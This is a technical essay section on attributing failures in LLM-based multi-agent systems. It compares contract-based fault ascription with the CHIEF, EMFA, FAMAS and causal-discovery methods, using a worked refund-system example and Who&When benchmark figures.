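### Component contracts

*Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020) defines *fault ascription* as identifying the components whose faulty behaviour caused a system to fail. This requires more than listing the components that broke their specifications, or *contracts*, because some violations don't affect the outcome.

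Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, separate the violations that mattered from the rest. They need the log of one run, a contract for each component, and a requirement for the whole system that always holds if every component keeps its contract. The test has four steps:

1. Cut the suspect component's trace just before it broke its contract.
2. Cut each other component's trace at the point where it could no longer have happened that way.
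3. Continue the cut traces in every way the contracts allow.
4. If no continuation violates the system's requirement, the suspect's violation is a cause.

Without the second step, the altered run could be impossible. For example, the checker might approve a proposal that nobody had made.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei tried this on a model of a pacemaker in which two components broke their contracts. One failed to signal that a minimum interval had passed. The other later triggered a heartbeat 200 milliseconds after the previous one, instead of waiting the required 850 or more. The early beat did not depend on the missing signal, so only the second component was to blame, and a method that looked for the earliest deviation would have picked the wrong one.

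We can write contracts for the refund system too. The reader's summary must match the order record, the planner may propose a refund only if the summary presents the order as eligible, and the checker may approve only orders that qualify. The checker would have rejected the proposal if it had met its contract, and the planner would have had to decline the refund if the reader had met its own, so both violations are causes. The planner alone is not a cause, because it met its contract and the method never counts a set of components as a cause when all of them met theirs.

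The contract method treats it as certain that a correct summary would have prevented the refund, because it assumes that the planner would have done what it should. The error rates support only a probability between 89% and 100%. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) warns about this problem and lists two preconditions for a sound analysis: the log must contain the necessary observations, and the model must match the real system.

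The method can also identify a trivial violation as a cause. Suppose the reader's only mistake was misspelling the customer's name. If the analysis treats the corrected summary as a different message, it discards everything that followed, including the checker's approval. The checker then satisfies its contract in every continuation, so no refund follows and the misspelling counts as a cause. To avoid this, someone has to decide in advance which differences between messages matter.

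### Why language models rarely have contracts

A program can test whether the checker approved an order outside the refund period, but it can't easily test whether a model followed an instruction to "summarise the order accurately and helpfully", because many different summaries would be acceptable and the instruction has no criterion for ruling out the rest.

In many agent systems, one model writes another's instructions during the run, so the instructions may be faulty. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a search limited to places within a five-minute walk. A coordinating model gave an instruction at step 14, a web-browsing agent ignored the limit at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. It is unclear whether the coordinator should have stated the limit better or the browsing agent should have respected it anyway.

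Clear instructions rarely guarantee success, since every component can follow its instructions and the team can still answer a research question wrongly. The contract method cannot attribute such a failure to any component, because none of them broke its contract.

### Building a graph and writing the missing contracts

Wang, Wu and colleagues have a language model write substitutes for the contracts. Their method, CHIEF, works as follows:

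1. Divide the log into subtasks, using human-written solutions to similar tasks as a guide.
2. Extract what each component observed, thought, did and produced in each subtask.
3. Link the subtasks, the components and the steps. A link between two steps records which output became which input.
4. Write a "virtual oracle" for each subtask, which lists its goal, its preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success.
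5. Go through the subtasks from last to first. Where one falls short of its oracle, look for the component and then the step at fault.
6. Clear any step that inherited its error from an earlier one, or whose error a later step corrected.

CHIEF has a separate rule for loops. If a planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, the planner is responsible. If it tries new approaches and the component carrying them out keeps failing, that component is responsible.

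A virtual oracle is a weaker standard than a contract because a model writes it after the failure, with the rest of the log as input. The oracle may therefore partly reflect what the components did.

Invented links can also lead to a wrong diagnosis, as Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If CHIEF wrongly links the planner's proposal to the checker's mistake, the sixth step can clear the checker of blame, even if the checker had opened the order record and ignored it. Reyd and colleagues found that false links did not reduce the accuracy of their search for causes, but their method tested each candidate with known equations, which CHIEF does not have.

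In tests on the long logs of Who&When, the benchmark from the previous section, giving the model a graph raised step accuracy from 5% to 19% but lowered component accuracy from 50% to 38%. Adding the oracles and the final screening raised step accuracy to 29% and component accuracy to 78%.

### Working back from the visible symptom

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present a method called EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA first works out from the task alone what a successful answer would need. It then searches the last five steps of the run for the final answer, where the failure shows, and starts its analysis there. If the run ended without an answer, it starts from the last step.

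From there, EMFA follows the links backwards and collects every step whose output contributed to the final one. A language model then reads these steps in their original order and marks where an error entered, where it was passed on or changed, and where a component corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. Each search returns at most two suspected causes. The model then judges whether a small repair to each would have prevented the failure, but EMFA never runs the repaired version to check.

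In the refund run, EMFA would trace back from the payment through the approval and the proposal to the summary. If it had the order record to compare with the summary, it could mark the summary as the place where the error entered. But the checker made a mistake of its own, and EMFA has to choose one step. The choice between the reader and the checker depends on EMFA's rules about responsibility, such as distinguishing the author of a plan from the component that carries it out, rather than on the graph.

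EMFA found the right step in 19 of the 58 long logs, but in only 1 without the search along the links. The search for loops helped it find the right step in only one more long log, but raised step accuracy on the short logs from 33% to 50%.

### Reversing the data flow

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, build a graph of which output went into which input, then reverse every arrow. They argue that causation for good or bad performance runs opposite to the flow of data.

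Their own example contradicts this. An agent that collects data passes incomplete data to an agent that analyses it, and the analysis fails. Both the data and the causal influence go from the first agent to the second. In the refund system, a reversed arrow from the proposal to the summary would imply that changing the proposal could change a summary that already existed. Reversed arrows are useful for guiding a search, as in EMFA, but they don't form a causal graph.

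To find the responsible component, Ma and colleagues estimate each component's Shapley value and multiply it by the improvement they would expect if it had performed normally. To find the step, they describe each step by its complexity, its timing, its interactions and the quality of its content. A *causal discovery* algorithm, which infers a causal diagram from statistical patterns, then searches for links among these features. The method estimates the strength of each link by regression, multiplies the strengths along each path from a step to the failure, and adds the products.

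Ma and colleagues also repaired 50 failed runs according to the diagnosis and ran them again from the repaired step. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% with a random one. The comparison with random repairs shows that the diagnosis, or the repair based on it, did more than give the system another try. But as with other repairs, success doesn't show that the original step was at fault.

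### Comparing runs that passed with runs that failed

Programmers have long looked for faults by checking which parts of a program run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents with a method called FAMAS, which runs the failed task another 20 times from the beginning. A language model then sorts all the steps into types, each defined by component, action and result. A shop that can't re-run its system could use archived runs on similar orders instead.

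The basic score of an action is the average of two fractions:

score = ½ × (failed runs with the action / all failed runs + failed runs with the action / all runs with the action)

FAMAS multiplies this by (1 + β) and (1 + γ), where β is the share of the component's actions that are of this type and γ is the share of the component's runs in which the action occurs. Two further adjustments deal with actions repeated within a run.

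We can calculate the scores for 1,000 typical runs of the refund system on orders that do not qualify for a refund, again adding a component that greets every customer. The system wrongly pays in 130 of those runs.

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Basic score | FAMAS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 130 | 870 | 0.57 | 2.26 |
| Wrong summary | 90 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
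| Proposal | 130 | 130 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Approval | 130 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Payment | 130 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The basic score favours the steps closest to the outcome, because every refund needs an approval and a payment. It gives the wrong summary and the harmless greeting almost the same score. The two extra factors make this worse by favouring components that always do the same thing, so the greeting ranks above even the approval. But on Who&When, these factors raised the number of correct answers from 39 to 43 out of 184, and the adjustments for repeated actions raised it to 54. Those adjustments make no difference in the refund system because each component acts at most once.

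The comparison also doesn't work if every run fails. The second fraction is then 1 for every action, so the score only measures how common an action is. Ge and colleagues give the lack of successful runs as the main reason another standard formula found just 4 of the 184 errors.

FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure. It found an average of 54 errors with 20 re-runs and 46 with 5.

### Which scores we can compare

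In the table, the first figure in each Who&When pair is for the benchmark's 58 long logs and the second is for its 126 short ones. For TRAIL, another benchmark of agent failures, the two figures cover web research and software repair.

| Method | Benchmark | Model | Correct answer supplied? | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | Who&When | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 77.6% / 76.8% | 29.3% / 52.0% |
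| CHIEF | Who&When | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 72.4% / 68.8% | 29.3% / 45.6% |
| EMFA | Who&When | GPT-4o | No | 74.1% / 66.7% | 32.8% / 50.0% |
| EMFA | Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 61.4% / 55.6% | 24.6% / 40.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Who&When (test portion) | Not stated | Not stated | 56.8% / 48.5% | 18.2% / 36.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | TRAIL | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 44.6% / 14.3% |
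| FAMAS | Who&When | Qwen2.5-72B | Yes, to grade the re-runs | 62.1% / 55.6% | 41.4% / 23.8% (type of action) |

The two CHIEF rows are a fair comparison because they differ only in whether the correct answer was supplied. Supplying the answer helped to find the component in both sets of logs, but it helped to find the step only in the short logs.

The tests of EMFA with GPT-4o and CHIEF without the answer used similar conditions but different models. EMFA led by two of the 58 long logs, which could easily be chance. With a DeepSeek model, EMFA scored lower than CHIEF did with an older DeepSeek model. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between these two methods.

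FAMAS has the highest score on long logs, 41.4%, but its task is easier than that of the other methods. If an agent makes the same bad search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS treats both as one type of action, whereas the other methods have to name the exact step. FAMAS also uses evidence from 20 extra runs.

The figures from Ma and colleagues are the hardest to interpret. They kept only a tenth of the logs for testing, about 13 short and 6 long, so a single long log changes accuracy on the long logs by about 17 percentage points. Their figures for competing methods match those that Ge and colleagues report on the whole benchmark for judges given the correct answer, so they probably compared methods on different sets of logs. They also report that reversing the arrows improved step accuracy on the short logs by 8 points, a difference of about one log.

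None of these methods clearly outperforms a current model with a simple prompt. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of short logs and 36% of long ones, though those tests covered only about half of the benchmark. A graph may still improve such a model, but testing that would require running the same model on the same logs with and without the graph. Unlike a bare answer, a graph also gives the investigator specific links to check. But Who&When labels only one component and one step per log, so even a perfect score would not show that the links were right.

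### What causal discovery needs

Causal discovery works by testing which variables remain related when others are held constant. Across many refund runs, wrong summaries go with approvals. Among runs with a proposal, they no longer do, because the checker approves half of all proposals whatever the summary said. An algorithm can conclude that the summary affects the approval only through the proposal. To trust such a conclusion, we need four conditions:

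- **Causal Markov condition.** Once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that tell us anything more about it are its own effects.
- **Faithfulness.** Effects don't cancel out exactly. If a wrong summary made the planner more likely to propose a refund but made the checker stricter by just enough to compensate, the data would show no relation between summaries and refunds.
- **No hidden common causes.** Nothing unrecorded influences two of the variables.
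- **Enough independent runs.** The tests need many examples of the same variables.

Ma and colleagues assume the first two and replace the third with "contextual sufficiency", the assumption that numbers computed from the task, the configuration and the course of the run capture all the shared influences. They prove that, under these assumptions, their algorithm finds the true structure as the amount of data grows. But they also mention hidden influences such as fluctuations in outside services, and numbers computed from a log can't be relied on to capture something the log doesn't record.

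A single log can't meet the last condition. It contains one summary, one proposal and one approval, and one value of each isn't enough to show whether they vary together. A run with 50 steps doesn't provide 50 independent examples either, because each step depends on earlier ones and different components do different things.

Combining logs helps to infer causes only if the logs describe the same system. Who&When covers 127 systems, and the fifth step may be a web search in one and a calculation in another. An algorithm trained on all their logs can learn what decisive errors tend to look like, but not which step depended on which in a particular run.

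Who&When also contains only failed runs, so we can't use it to estimate how a step changes the chance of failure. Leaving out the successful runs can create false correlations. Suppose two unrelated faults each occur in 20% of runs, either one causes a failure, and nothing else does. Among the failures, the second fault is present in every run without the first, but in only 20% of runs with it, so the first fault would seem to prevent the second.

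The order of steps still settles the direction of a possible link, but not whether the link exists.

### Checking one link in the refund run

Suppose the refund log contains only outputs. The summary lists the order as eligible, and the proposal repeats this. CHIEF or EMFA would probably link the proposal to the summary. But if the reader and the planner shared a memory containing a false note, as in the earlier example, the note could have misled both and produced the same log.

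| Evidence | If the planner relied on the summary | If it relied only on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in this run | Both present the order as eligible | The same |
| Archived runs | Proposals after 90% of wrong summaries and 10% of right ones | The same |
| The planner's recorded input | Contains the summary | May or may not contain it |
| 20 re-runs with a right summary and everything else unchanged | About 2 proposals | About 18 proposals |

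The planner's input is the easiest place to look. If it is complete and doesn't contain the summary, the planner couldn't have relied on the summary directly. If it does contain the summary, the planner may have relied on it, but its presence doesn't prove that. A distinctive mistake that appears in the summary and the proposal but nowhere else would be better evidence that the planner used the summary, though it wouldn't show that the proposal depended on it.

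Re-runs can settle that question. If about 18 out of 20 re-runs produced the proposal, that would refute the claim that the planner's decision depended on the summary, even if its written reasoning cited it. If the investigator has neither the input nor a way to re-run the planner, the link is plausible but unverified. The investigator should then mark it as an assumption in the graph and check whether the reader would still be to blame without that assumption.
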